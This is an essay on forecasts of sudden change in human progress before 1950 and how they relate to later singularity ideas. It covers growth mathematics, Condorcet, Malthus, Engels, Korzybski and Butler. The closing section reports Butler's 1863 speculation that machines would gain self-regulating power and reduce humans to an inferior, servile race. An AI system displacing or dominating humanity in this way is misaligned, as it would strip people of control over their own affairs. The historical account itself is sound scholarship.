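# Forecasts before 1950 of a sudden change in human progress, and their relation to later singularity forecasts

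## What a forecast of sudden change claims

Between the 1790s and the 1940s, several writers in Europe and America argued that human progress was speeding up and would pass into something new. They included the French mathematician Condorcet, the American historian Henry Adams and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The boldest of them forecast a sudden change after which human life or thought would follow rules that the earlier trend does not predict. Since the 1980s, the term "technological singularity" has been used for a similar forecast, of a point at which technical progress becomes so fast or so alien that human affairs as we know them cannot continue. Historians of the singularity often call the early writers its precursors, meaning that they anticipated the idea, whether or not anyone later read them. Whether that label fits depends on how the singularity is defined.

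### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and a founder of computing. In an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam was paraphrasing and did not date the conversation, but later writers have often printed the sentence as von Neumann's own words.

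I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed a mechanism for sudden change. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

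Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the name of the event. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is his January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, in which he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he argued that technology would soon create such intelligence and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

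Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes a future period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil derived this forecast from a "law of accelerating returns", under which each stage of biological or technical evolution supplies the tools for the next and so speeds it up.

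These four predicted different things. Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. In 2010, Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* listed nine meanings of the term, including a point beyond which prediction fails and a rate of progress that goes to infinity.

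### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-curve growth

All these forecasts involve something that grows faster and faster, and that description covers curves with very different ends.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 2 after ten years, 32 after fifty, 1,024 after a hundred and roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ after a thousand. It never becomes infinite, because t years contain only t/10 doublings, and doubling a finite quantity a finite number of times gives a finite quantity.

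The curve also has no special point where growth turns explosive. Kurzweil calls such a point the "knee", but its position depends on the scale of the drawing. In a plot of the example's first century, the line seems to bend around year 70, while in a plot of two centuries it seems to bend around year 170. In Kurzweil's own parable of lily pads on a lake, the sudden catastrophe comes from the size of the lake, a limit outside the growth formula. The lily pads double every few days, and the owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings multiply their area by 128, which fills the lake.

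Hyperbolic growth is different, because its doubling time shrinks fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a definite date. The simplest case is x = 100/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed one. If T is year 100, x starts at 1 in year 0 and reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so any number of them add up to less than 100 years, and infinitely many fit in before T. A year before T, x is 100, and about nine hours before, it is 100,000. At T the formula divides by zero and has no value, so "reaches infinity at T" means that x passes every finite bound before T.

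A quantity's doubling times can keep shrinking without the quantity ever reaching infinity at a finite date. If the doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4, and so on, the intervals shrink but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. This is close to what Kurzweil means by "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He concedes that, mathematically, the growth rates therefore remain finite and there is no rupture.

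Sandberg expresses the difference in one equation, where knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ. If φ is 1, each unit of knowledge yields new knowledge at a constant rate, and growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, each unit yields new knowledge faster as the total grows, and X becomes infinite at a finite date. A model by the economist Michael Kremer shows how this could happen. In the model, people live at subsistence, so population rises with the technology that feeds them. Technology improves in proportion both to population, which includes the inventors, and to the existing technology they build on. Population therefore grows hyperbolically, with a yearly increase proportional to its own square, so doubling the population quadruples the increase.

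Some economists reject such equations because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg answers that no model has to hold for all time, and that a formula may fit the data well up to some date and fail beyond it. He cites the physicist Didier Sornette and a co-author, who hold that infinities of this kind never occur in nature, and that one in a model signals an abrupt change of regime, as when a substance changes phase. On this reading, something else must have replaced the old trend by date T, but the formula does not show what it will be.

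An S-curve, or logistic growth, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a limit. Sandberg's example is knowledge in a universe with only so many useful facts to find: discoveries breed discoveries at first, and then the remaining ones get harder to reach. Physical growth meets a limit sooner or later as well. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light commands a volume that rises only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outruns. Take a quantity that starts at 1, doubles about every ten years at first, and has a limit of 1,000. Beside the other two examples it looks like this:

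| Year | Doubling every ten years | 100/(100 − t) | S-curve with limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| 90 | 512 | 10 | 339 |
| 99 | 955 | 100 | 489 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 506 |
| 150 | 32,768 | −2 (meaningless) | 970 |

The hyperbola is the only one of the three curves that reaches infinity at a finite date, but it is the smallest of them for almost the whole century and overtakes the exponential only about five weeks before the end. The S-curve and the exponential differ by 3 per cent in year 50, which is less than the error in most historical statistics, but by year 150 the exponential is more than thirty times larger. Anyone who extends a curve from its early part is therefore assuming its later shape, and has to defend that choice on other grounds.

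### What makes it a singularity forecast

In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for the think tank Sapience Project, Amnon Eden reduced the singularity literature to three features. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar, economic output or the pace of evolutionary milestones. Discontinuity is a turning point in history, and people living before it cannot foresee or understand the events that follow it. Superintelligence is the arrival of artificial or posthuman minds so much more intelligent than present ones that measures such as IQ become meaningless.

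Four years earlier, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) had treated two features, acceleration and discontinuity, as jointly necessary and sufficient. Eden later explained that they had taken superintelligence as implied. A more recent philosophical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows the 2012 version, in which the accelerated growth of some quantity results in a discontinuity.

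The choice of definition affects which early writers count. Someone who expected runaway growth in knowledge or coal consumption, but thought ordinary human beings would remain, meets only the two-part definition. So does von Neumann, if Ulam reported him fully. That is awkward for the three-part definition, since Eden traces the modern sense of the term to the conversation Ulam reported.

An argument for one of these features may also fail to support the others. Eden and colleagues set out the usual case in four steps: (1) technological progress has long been accelerating; (2) there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several decades; (3) if it does, the results will radically transform bodies, minds, societies and economies; (4) such a transformation is therefore likely. The physicist Theodore Modis disputes the second step, arguing that progress which appears to accelerate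 always levels off, as an S-curve does. The third step also needs more support than it usually gets, because exponential growth can make a change large without making it a break. To predict a break, a forecast also needs either a hyperbolic formula with a date in it or a threshold that the growing quantity crosses, like the edge of the lake.

Crossing a threshold can produce a sudden change even without acceleration. Sandberg describes a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. People hardly notice differences between minds far below their own, so the machines seem to stand still for a long time and then pass quickly through the narrow human range. By contrast, Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity,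 because on a cosmic scale the next step matters no more than earlier rises in complexity did.

To sort the early forecasts, it helps to ask whether the writer gave a date and what they expected to drive the change, because definitions alone are not enough.

Vinge saw why a date matters. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, and a forecaster can repeat "within thirty years" indefinitely. Vinge therefore named calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. An undated forecast can never be late, so readers can examine only its reasoning.

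Von Neumann expected technology in general to drive the change, while Good expected machines that design machines to drive it. Vinge allowed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computer networks and biological improvement of the brain. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky treated "accelerating change", the view that technological change feeds on itself, as a separate school of thought from the "intelligence explosion". The two are easy to confuse, but they fail under different conditions. A measured trend fails when the measurements flatten. Good's loop of machines designing better machines fails if each improvement adds more to the difficulty of finding the next one than to the machines' ability to find it, which could happen even while every other technology advanced rapidly.

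### Progress, prophecy and the year 1950

Belief in progress is much older and more common than forecasts of sudden change. Eden and colleagues observe that many philosophers have thought the cosmos was increasing in intelligence, power or value, whether at a constant or an accelerating rate. Someone who expects the next century to be richer and better informed than the last, by much the same means, is extending a trend. A forecast of sudden change includes a point where extrapolating the trend fails, which Vinge called "a throwing away of all the previous rules".

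In practice, the border is blurred. Eden and colleagues begin their history with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, whose *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) describes human culture as ascending to a limit of absolute knowing. They admit that his account does not involve technology. It also lacks a measurable quantity, and Hegel counts as a forecaster only on a generous reading.

Religious prophecy of an end time predicts a sudden break without basing it on a trend. Its authority is revelation, and a believer in the Last Judgement need not think that anything has been speeding up. Critics reply that the singularity is prophecy too, "the rapture of the nerds", and several contributors to *Singularity Hypotheses* class belief in it as religious. This view has some support, since Teilhard was a priest, and Eden and colleagues trace Kurzweil's description of God as the end point of evolution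 to him. The grounds a writer gives are a better test than tone, because a devout writer may argue from fossils and an atheist from faith. If the writer relies on a trend or mechanism that other people could check, and whose failure would count against the conclusion, the claim is a forecast and can be assessed as one.

This report counts forecasts made before 1950 as early. One reason for that cutoff is that later forecasters could point to working electronic computers, which engineers were improving every year, while earlier writers had to argue from libraries, steam engines, radium or natural selection. Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence appeared in 1950. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, before he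 gave it that name.

The other reason concerns influence. The later writers cite one another, so similarities between them need little explanation. Vinge quotes Ulam and Good, and Kurzweil quotes all three. A similarity between Kurzweil and someone writing in 1904 might come from reading, a common source or coincidence, and each case needs its own evidence. Vinge's account is a reason not to assume that a later writer had read an earlier one. He began using the term "singularity" in 1982 and, in an interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described looking at precursors when he wrote his essay for NASA a decade later.

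The 1950 cutoff does not separate the forecasts perfectly. Ulam had known von Neumann for some 25 years, and their undated conversation could have taken place before or after 1950. Turing, writing about machines that take control, referred to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, so the idea of superior machines predates electronics. Teilhard's main book was not published until 1955, but he wrote it around 1940, and a forecast should be dated by when it was written.

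## Arguments from how knowledge accumulates: Condorcet, Engels and Korzybski

Unlike food and fuel, knowledge can build up because people can use it and pass it on without using it up. Each generation starts from what earlier ones found out, and if those findings make new ones easier to reach, progress speeds up. Condorcet argued along these lines in the 1790s, the German socialist Friedrich Engels in the 1840s and the Polish engineer Alfred Korzybski in 1921. All three gave reasons to expect rapid growth. A forecast of sudden change also needs a point where the old trend stops being a guide, and they differed a great deal on this.

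### Condorcet's ten epochs

Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from France's revolutionary government. In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad (2019) counts Condorcet's opposition to the execution of Louis XVI as a major reason for the warrant against him. Condorcet died in prison in 1794, and the book came out the next year. He had intended it as the outline of a longer work containing the proofs, so many of its claims lack the support he planned to give them.

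Condorcet's *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* (English edition, 1796) divides the past into nine epochs and adds a tenth for the future. The first epochs cover hunting hordes, herding, and farming up to the invention of the alphabet. The next cover the rise and decline of ancient science, the Middle Ages, the revival of learning and the age of printing, and the ninth runs from Descartes to the French Republic. The later epochs are shorter. The Crusades and the printing press are about 350 years apart, printing and Descartes about 190, and Descartes and the Republic about 150. Condorcet did not fit a curve to these lengths, and they would be poor evidence of acceleration because historians have more records of recent centuries and tend to divide them more finely.

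Condorcet aimed to show that human "perfectibility" has no limit that anyone could specify. In the translator's note to *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind: Tenth Epoch* (2004), Keith Michael Baker explains that the English word implies absolute perfection more strongly than the French one did, and prefers words such as "betterment". Condorcet did not think that improvement had been continuous, since one of his epochs is a long decline of learning. But he held that from his own time onwards progress might vary in speed but could never reverse, as long as the earth remained fit for human life.

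The last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, opens with a defence of forecasting. Condorcet argued that the natural sciences rest on the belief that nature's laws are constant, and saw no reason why this belief should not also apply to the human mind. He thought a philosopher could therefore predict the future from the past, with as much confidence as the observations support. Condorcet hoped for equality between nations, greater equality within each nation, and a real improvement of human beings.

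He then considered an obvious obstacle to endless discovery. A mind can hold only so much, so learning what others have found should eventually take up all its powers. Condorcet answered that knowledge becomes more compact as it grows. Researchers gather scattered facts under general laws and find simpler ways to express them, until an ordinary student can follow what once took the ablest minds great effort. The instruments, methods and language of the intellect can improve even if the intellect itself stays the same.

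Because of this compression, progress in the sciences improves teaching, and better teaching speeds up the sciences in turn. This feedback is central to Condorcet's forecast. As an example, he said that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton had learned or discovered. As further aids, he proposed tables that show the connections among many facts at a glance and a universal language of signs, which people could learn along with each science, as they learn algebra.

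Condorcet also estimated that even in the most enlightened countries, barely one in fifty talented people received the schooling to develop their gifts. Universal instruction could therefore multiply the number of trained minds by up to fifty. A country can make that gain only once, because when all its talented children are in school, any further growth has to come from a larger population or better teaching.

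The argument so far doesn't require human nature to change, but at the end of the chapter Condorcet asked whether the body and mind could improve too. He expected people to live longer because of medicine, better food and housing, and the end of extreme poverty and extreme wealth. Eventually they would die only from accidents or slow decay. They would not become immortal, but the average length of life would keep rising.

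Condorcet distinguished two ways the average lifespan could keep rising. If it starts at 40 years, the next century adds 20, and each later century adds half as much as the one before, the average keeps rising but never reaches 80. If every century adds one year instead, the average eventually passes any given number. He called both kinds of increase "indefinite" and admitted that nobody yet knew which applied to human beings.

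Condorcet thought heredity might extend progress to the human faculties themselves. Breeders improve domestic animals, and children inherit their parents' features, so he suggested that children might also inherit the bodily basis of intellect and moral feeling. Education might improve that basis in the parents, who would then pass the improvement on. Geneticists later rejected this kind of inheritance, but the suggestion matters because it describes a feedback that improves the mind itself, with people who learn more having children better able to learn.

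Condorcet gave no dates for any of this. He wrote that a period "must one day arrive", and that a moment will come when the sun shines only on free nations. He came closest to a timetable in politics, where he expected the whole of the Americas to become independent shortly, and most of the mainland had done so by 1825. For his larger hopes he predicted only a direction, so those forecasts cannot be tested against a particular year.

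### Prasad's claim and the jury theorem

Prasad, who studies how to align AI with human values, argues that historians of the singularity start too late. In Prasad's view, Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically, to present history as accelerating, and to make predictions that singularity writers repeated two centuries later. These include the indefinite extension of life and of intelligence, which Kurzweil predicted independently. Prasad uses "intelligence explosion" broadly, for any hypothesis that accelerating knowledge and technology will radically change humanity. Condorcet's ideas would not count as one in Good's original sense, in which machines design better machines.

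The mathematical model comes from Condorcet's earlier essay on probability and majority decisions, published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group vote honestly on whether a statement is true, and each judges correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, the majority of a large group is more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

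For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Take p = 0.6. A single voter is right with probability 0.6. With three voters, either all of them are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 0.648. The same sum for larger groups gives:

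| Voters | Probability that the majority is right | Average gain per added voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | – |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.0025 |

Prasad calls the limit of 1 "Condorcet's singularity" and describes a virtuous cycle leading towards it. In this cycle, groups that judge better choose better instruction, which raises p, and better technology, which improves health and so raises n. Both increases improve the group's judgement further. For example, if schooling raises p from 0.6 to 0.7, the probability that a majority of 11 voters is right rises from 0.753 to 0.922.

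The theorem is nevertheless a poor model of an explosion. Its formula does not include time, so getting a date from it would require a law for how population or schooling changes from year to year. When p is between 1/2 and 1, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, but it stays below 1 for any finite number. Condorcet himself thought that population might have to stop growing.

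The probability also levels off below a ceiling, as the last column of the table shows, whereas a hyperbola keeps getting steeper as it approaches its date. Even if feedback raises n or p, the room for improvement shrinks. Near-certainty about one yes-or-no question is also very different from unlimited knowledge, which would depend on how many questions people can find and answer.

If voters are misinformed enough that p is below one half, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. When p is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right with probability 0.021. The theorem also requires voters to judge independently. If 101 people all repeat what one teacher told them, they are no more reliable than the teacher, and a common education could have that effect. Condorcet saw this danger, and Prasad reports that he wanted citizens to vote by mail rather than in large meetings, where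 factions would form.

The loop between science and teaching would have supported Prasad's argument better. If the stock of knowledge K grows by rK a year, and better teaching raises the rate r in proportion to K, growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model of population. If r instead rises for a while and then levels off, growth eventually becomes exponential. Condorcet wrote that the mutual influence of science and teaching is "incessantly increased", which fits either curve, and he gave no rate that would distinguish them.

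Some passages suggest that Condorcet foresaw a break. He told his readers they were "approaching the era of one of the grand revolutions of the human race". He also described a threshold, saying that once knowledge reaches "a certain pitch" in many nations at once, liberty, virtue and respect for human rights become inseparable from it. When he asked whether population would one day outrun food, he declined to answer, because by then people would know so much more that his contemporaries could "scarcely form an idea" of it. This resembles Vinge's remark that no one can see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

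Yet the revolution he had in mind was the spread of political and scientific enlightenment, which he could already see in France and America. His method also rules out a break in the strict sense, because he assumes that the laws behind past progress will continue to operate. He predicts more schools, better medicine, fewer wars and equal rights for women, all from causes already at work in his ninth epoch. Condorcet therefore forecasts acceleration and a gradual improvement of minds, but not the discontinuity that both of Eden's definitions of a singularity require. Prasad's claim holds only under a broader definition that doesn't require a discontinuity.

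### Malthus: an unknown limit and no limit

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus gave the most influential early reply to Condorcet, and also answered the English radical William Godwin. He published the book anonymously, but it was so successful that he soon expanded it under his own name. He mainly argued that unchecked population doubles at regular intervals (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), while food supply grows only by a fixed amount (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), so population always presses against the food supply.

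Condorcet had anticipated a version of this. He accepted that population might one day outgrow the means of subsistence, but thought that day was very far off. By then, he expected, people would understand that they had a duty to give their children happiness rather than fill the earth with "useless and wretched" ones, and they would limit births.

In a separate chapter on the indefinite prolongation of life, Malthus found no sign in recorded history that the natural human lifespan had lengthened. Climate, diet and habits lengthen or shorten lives, but he distinguished this variation from a steady increase. He then used Condorcet's own premise, that nature's laws are constant, against him. If they are constant, he argued, long experience of human mortality is the best guide to the future, and anyone who expects a change without having seen a symptom of it has given up reasoning from experience.

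Malthus then argued that being unable to see a limit does not show that there is none. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep, who wanted small heads and small legs, had a maxim that some offspring will always have the desired quality to a greater degree than their parents. If that were true without end, the heads and legs would eventually shrink to nothing. Since this is absurd, the maxim must fail at some point, although nobody can say where. Malthus could still say that the sheep's head would never be as small as a rat's. Similarly, he argued, no gardener can claim to have seen the largest possible carnation, but no carnation will ever grow to the size of a cabbage.

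The argument works because a long run of improvements can add up to a small total. If breeders reduce a head by 10 per cent of its original size, then by 5, then by 2.5, and so on, every generation improves on the last, but the total reduction never reaches 20 per cent. Past improvement therefore does not show that improvement will continue at the same pace.

Malthus's reply to Condorcet is only partly fair. Condorcet had distinguished growth towards a ceiling from growth past every bound, and had said he did not know which described the length of human life. Malthus could fairly criticize him for using one word, "indefinite", for both, since a reader could then move from the modest claim to the grand one without noticing. Malthus also granted that selective breeding might improve people's size, strength and perhaps longevity to some degree. He doubted that it would ever become general, because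 it would mean condemning "all the bad specimens to celibacy".

Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the 1790s, as Condorcet hoped, mainly because far fewer people die in childhood or from infections. The maximum human age has risen much less, which is closer to what Malthus expected of the natural lifespan.

Malthus thought that recent discoveries had led clever men, in a state of "mental intoxication", to confuse subjects where nobody could prove any progress with those where progress was "marked, certain, and acknowledged". He accepted that science advances but objected to treating the human body as if it advanced too. An opponent could therefore avoid his objection by arguing only from the progress of science.

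### Engels and the geometrical growth of science

Engels (1844) published *Outlines of a Critique of Political Economy* in the *Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher*, a short-lived radical journal. He asked where anyone had proved that the output of the land increases only arithmetically. He agreed that the area of land is limited and that extra labour may not raise the harvest proportionally, but he argued that economists had left out science.

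Population grows in proportion to the size of the previous generation. Science, Engels argued, grows in proportion to the knowledge that the previous generation hands down, and so it too advances in a geometrical progression, "under the most ordinary conditions". As an equation this is

dK/dt = rK,

where K is knowledge and r is a constant. Its solution is K = K₀eʳᵗ, with K₀ the knowledge at the start, and its doubling time is 0.693/r. If r is 2 per cent a year, knowledge doubles about every 35 years and reaches 16 times its original size after 140. Engels had stated in words the case of Sandberg's growth equation in which φ equals 1.

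He did not measure r. His evidence consisted of examples, chiefly the contributions of the chemists Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig to farming in his century. He also cited the historian Archibald Alison's estimate that Britain could within ten years grow enough corn for six times its population. These examples show that science had raised yields and could raise them further, but they are far from enough to establish a constant rate of growth.

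Even if knowledge grows exponentially, the answer to Malthus must also show how much harvests rise with knowledge. Engels did not show this, and only asked rhetorically, "what is impossible to science?" If harvests rise in proportion to knowledge, knowledge need only grow as fast as population to keep everyone fed. But if harvests rise only with the square root of knowledge, doubling the harvest takes four times the knowledge, so knowledge must grow at twice the rate of population.

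Events have supported Engels on the main point. The world's population has grown about sevenfold since 1844, and food production has grown faster. Much of the increase in food came from science, though new farmland also contributed. Falling birth rates have also eased pressure on the food supply in recent decades, as Condorcet expected.

Engels forecast a sudden social revolution, but he derived it from competition rather than from the growth of science. He argued that producers do not know how much consumers need, so they make too much and then too little, which causes a trade crisis every five to seven years. Each crisis would be wider and worse than the last, ruining more small owners and enlarging the class that lives by its labour, until that class overturned the system.

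Engels wrote that science makes matters worse under competition, because owners use it against labour. His example was the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that he believed had put half the workers in its trade out of work and halved the wages of the rest. After the revolution, he expected the same science to reduce the labour that people have to do to a minimum. He therefore used the crises to argue that the old society must end, and his exponential law of scientific growth to argue that the new one need not starve. He gave no date for the revolution or the abundance. A reader can accept his law of scientific growth and still reject everything he wrote about crises.

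### Korzybski and the end of humanity's childhood

Korzybski combined the two ideas that Engels kept separate. After serving on the Eastern Front in the First World War, he wanted to know why a civilization so good at engineering had produced such a catastrophe. In *Manhood of Humanity*, Korzybski (1921) answered that different kinds of knowledge grow according to different laws, and that the widening gap between them causes wars and revolutions.

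Korzybski's argument starts from a definition of human beings. Plants capture and store energy. Animals can also move about and use the resources of many places, so he called them "space-binders". He called humans "time-binders" because they alone store up the work of the dead and add to it. He argued that nearly all of any generation's wealth, science and art is inherited from the labour of earlier people.

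He derived from this what he called the natural law of human progress. Let P be a starting quantity, R the ratio of each generation's progress to the previous generation's, and T the number of generations. The first generation makes progress PR, the second PR², and generation T makes PRᵀ, for a total of PR(Rᵀ − 1)/(R − 1). With R = 2 and T = 10, the tenth generation contributes 1,024P and the total is 2,046P. Korzybski mistakenly described these as 1,024 and 2,046 times the progress of the first generation. That generation made 2P, so the correct multiples are 512 and 1,023.

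The formula is Engels's law with time counted in generations instead of years. If a generation lasts 30 years, R = 2 corresponds to an r of about 2.3 per cent a year. Every exponential curve has the "always accelerating acceleration" that impressed Korzybski in progress of this kind.

Korzybski had no measurements to support the formula either. *Chapter 16* of a biography of him (Kodish, 2014) traces it to drafts from 1920. He began with the physicist's rule that work equals power multiplied by time, and let work stand for wealth and power for progress. He then added the factor Rᵀ to represent growth from one generation to the next, which gave W = TPRᵀ. In the published book he dropped the first T. Rᵀ does not follow from the physics; Korzybski assumed exponential growth when he added it, so the formula is not evidence for such growth.

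Korzybski's forecast rests on the claim that knowledge in natural science and technology grows geometrically (2, 4, 8, 16, 32), because each discovery leads to others, while ethics, law, economics and politics grow at best arithmetically (2, 4, 6, 8, 10). By the tenth step the first series has reached 1,024 and the second 20. Because the two kinds of knowledge depend on each other, he argued, the gap puts society under strain until a violent "jump", a war or a revolution, forces its ideas to catch up with its technology. He concluded that the jumps become more frequent and more violent as the gap widens from generation to generation.

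The two series do not by themselves support that conclusion. If society breaks down whenever the gap reaches a fixed size, the jumps become more frequent but stay the same size. If it breaks down whenever technology has advanced twice as far as social knowledge, the jumps grow larger but come at roughly equal intervals. For the jumps to become both larger and more frequent, the gap society can bear must widen over time, but more slowly than technology advances. Korzybski gave no reason to expect this. Even then, the jumps would not converge on a final date, because the growth is only exponential.

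Korzybski expected his great transition to end the jumps. He wrote that the close of the World War ended humanity's childhood and that humanity must soon enter adulthood. Once people learned that they are time-binders, they would put ethics, economics and government on a scientific footing, so that these too advanced according to PRᵀ. Every kind of knowledge would then keep pace with the others, the strain would disappear, and peaceful progress would follow. He placed the start of the change around 1918 but gave no year for its completion. He expected it to work through homes, schools, churches and newspapers, with results "gradual indeed but profound".

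He thus predicted a new era with its own rules, which Condorcet had not done, although he did not expect it to arrive suddenly. He also wrote that the years after the war were the beginning of permanent peace. A second world war began 18 years after the book appeared. Korzybski had promised peace only to a humanity that understood itself, so he could have replied that the world had not yet learned his lesson. But that reply would make the forecast impossible to test, because any war could then count as proof that the teaching had not gone far enough. His claim that violent jumps would become more frequent and more violent is easier to check. It looked strong in 1939 but has looked weaker since 1945, because no war on the scale of the Second World War has followed.

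The book found readers quickly. Montagu (1953), in *On Time-Binding and the Concept of Culture*, notes that it came out in June 1921 and reached a third printing by December and a fourth in 1923. Some early praise came from people close to the author. An advertisement in *The Nation* (1921) quoted the Columbia mathematician Cassius Keyser, who called the book "momentous", but Keyser had read and criticized the manuscript. Kodish reports in *Korzybski* (2014) that Walter Polakov, an engineer who had also helped with the manuscript, published several pieces about the book. He had also founded a "Time-binding Club" to discuss its ideas.

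Interest reached beyond this circle. According to chapter 26 of Kodish's biography (2014), a Dr Williams reviewed the book in the journal *Mental Hygiene*, and Korzybski began to read psychiatry after finding the review. In January 1923 he lectured to mathematicians at the universities of Illinois and Michigan. The following month William Leeds, a young heir to a tin-plate fortune, offered $10,000 in prizes for the best essay on time-binding and the best film scenario based on the book. Leeds then asked Korzybski to hold back the publicity, and by the end of March the plan had been abandoned.

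Opinions differ on how much lasting attention the book received. Kodish writes in *Changing Reputations* that Korzybski's work at first won "widespread review and respect", though Kodish is an advocate of general semantics, the system Korzybski later developed. The anthropologist Montagu, speaking at a lecture in Korzybski's memory, thought the book had attracted little notice. He had not read it until 1950, nearly thirty years after it came out.

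## Arguments from evolution: Butler's machines and Teilhard's convergence

Korzybski assumed that humans would go on doing the thinking, but other writers asked whether something might succeed humans, as animals had come after plants. From 1859 they could draw on Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In Darwin's theory, offspring vary, some of their variations are inherited, and some offspring survive and breed better than others. Over many generations this produces new species without anyone planning them. If machines or societies also vary, multiply and compete, they too should change cumulatively, and present-day humans may be only a stage in the process.

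### Thornton's calculator

In 1847, twelve years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the American religious paper *The Primitive Expounder* printed a joke about self-improving machines. It passed on a report from the editor of a school journal, who had seen a man demonstrate a crank-operated calculator that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. The editor feared that such machines would do great harm in classrooms. The *Expounder* added that machines "brought to greater perfection" might think of a plan to remedy all their own defects, and then produce ideas beyond any human mind.

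Singularity Weblog's *Seventeen Definitions of the Technological Singularity* credits the remark to the paper's editor, R. Thornton, and puts it first in a roughly chronological list. The paper was probably the one a library catalogue lists as *Expounder of primitive christianity*, from Ann Arbor, Michigan, with a fifth volume in 1848. A genealogical database, *Some Michigan vital records, arranged by counties* (2004), describes it as an organ of the Universalist Church and dates it to 1843–48. The remaining doubt is about the title, since both records use the longer one.

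Thornton had the core idea of Good's intelligence explosion but gave no reason to expect one. A hand-cranked multiplying machine is also far less capable than a machine that makes plans.

### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Samuel Butler left England in 1859 to farm sheep in New Zealand and read Darwin soon after he arrived. In 1862 he published a dialogue explaining Darwin's theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin came across a copy, praised its "clear and accurate" account and tried to get an English magazine to reprint it. The same newspaper published Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. Both pieces are in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

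Butler first argued that machines had advanced by "gigantic strides" while plants and animals changed slowly. He compared the lever, to which he traced all machinery, with the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He then proposed that machines form a new kingdom of life. The vegetable kingdom had developed from the mineral, the animal kingdom had followed the vegetable, and the mechanical kingdom had sprung up within "these last few ages".

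In Butler's account, usefulness to people plays the role of natural selection among machines, because buyers and builders keep the machines that serve them and drop the rest. He also pointed to traces of descent in machines. Early tobacco pipes had a broad, flat base under the bowl so that a smoker could rest the pipe on a table without burning the table. On the pipes of Butler's own day, only a small, useless knob remained, like a rudimentary organ in an animal. He also suggested that watches, which had developed from bulky thirteenth-century clocks, might one day drive clocks to extinction.

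Butler thought machines were also gaining control over themselves. Inventors kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power". The governor that holds a steam engine at a steady speed is one example. Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect is for people. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race," he wrote, and people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

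Butler thought life under the machines did not have to be unpleasant. Machines would have reason to treat people well, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He noted that machines already helped to make other machines, but he thought machines that could reproduce alone were a very distant prospect. He called human defeat "simply a question of time" and demanded the immediate destruction of every machine. If people found that impossible, he wrote, their servitude had already begun. Muehlhauser opens his timeline with this letter because in it Butler warns that machines could displace humanity and recommends giving them up.

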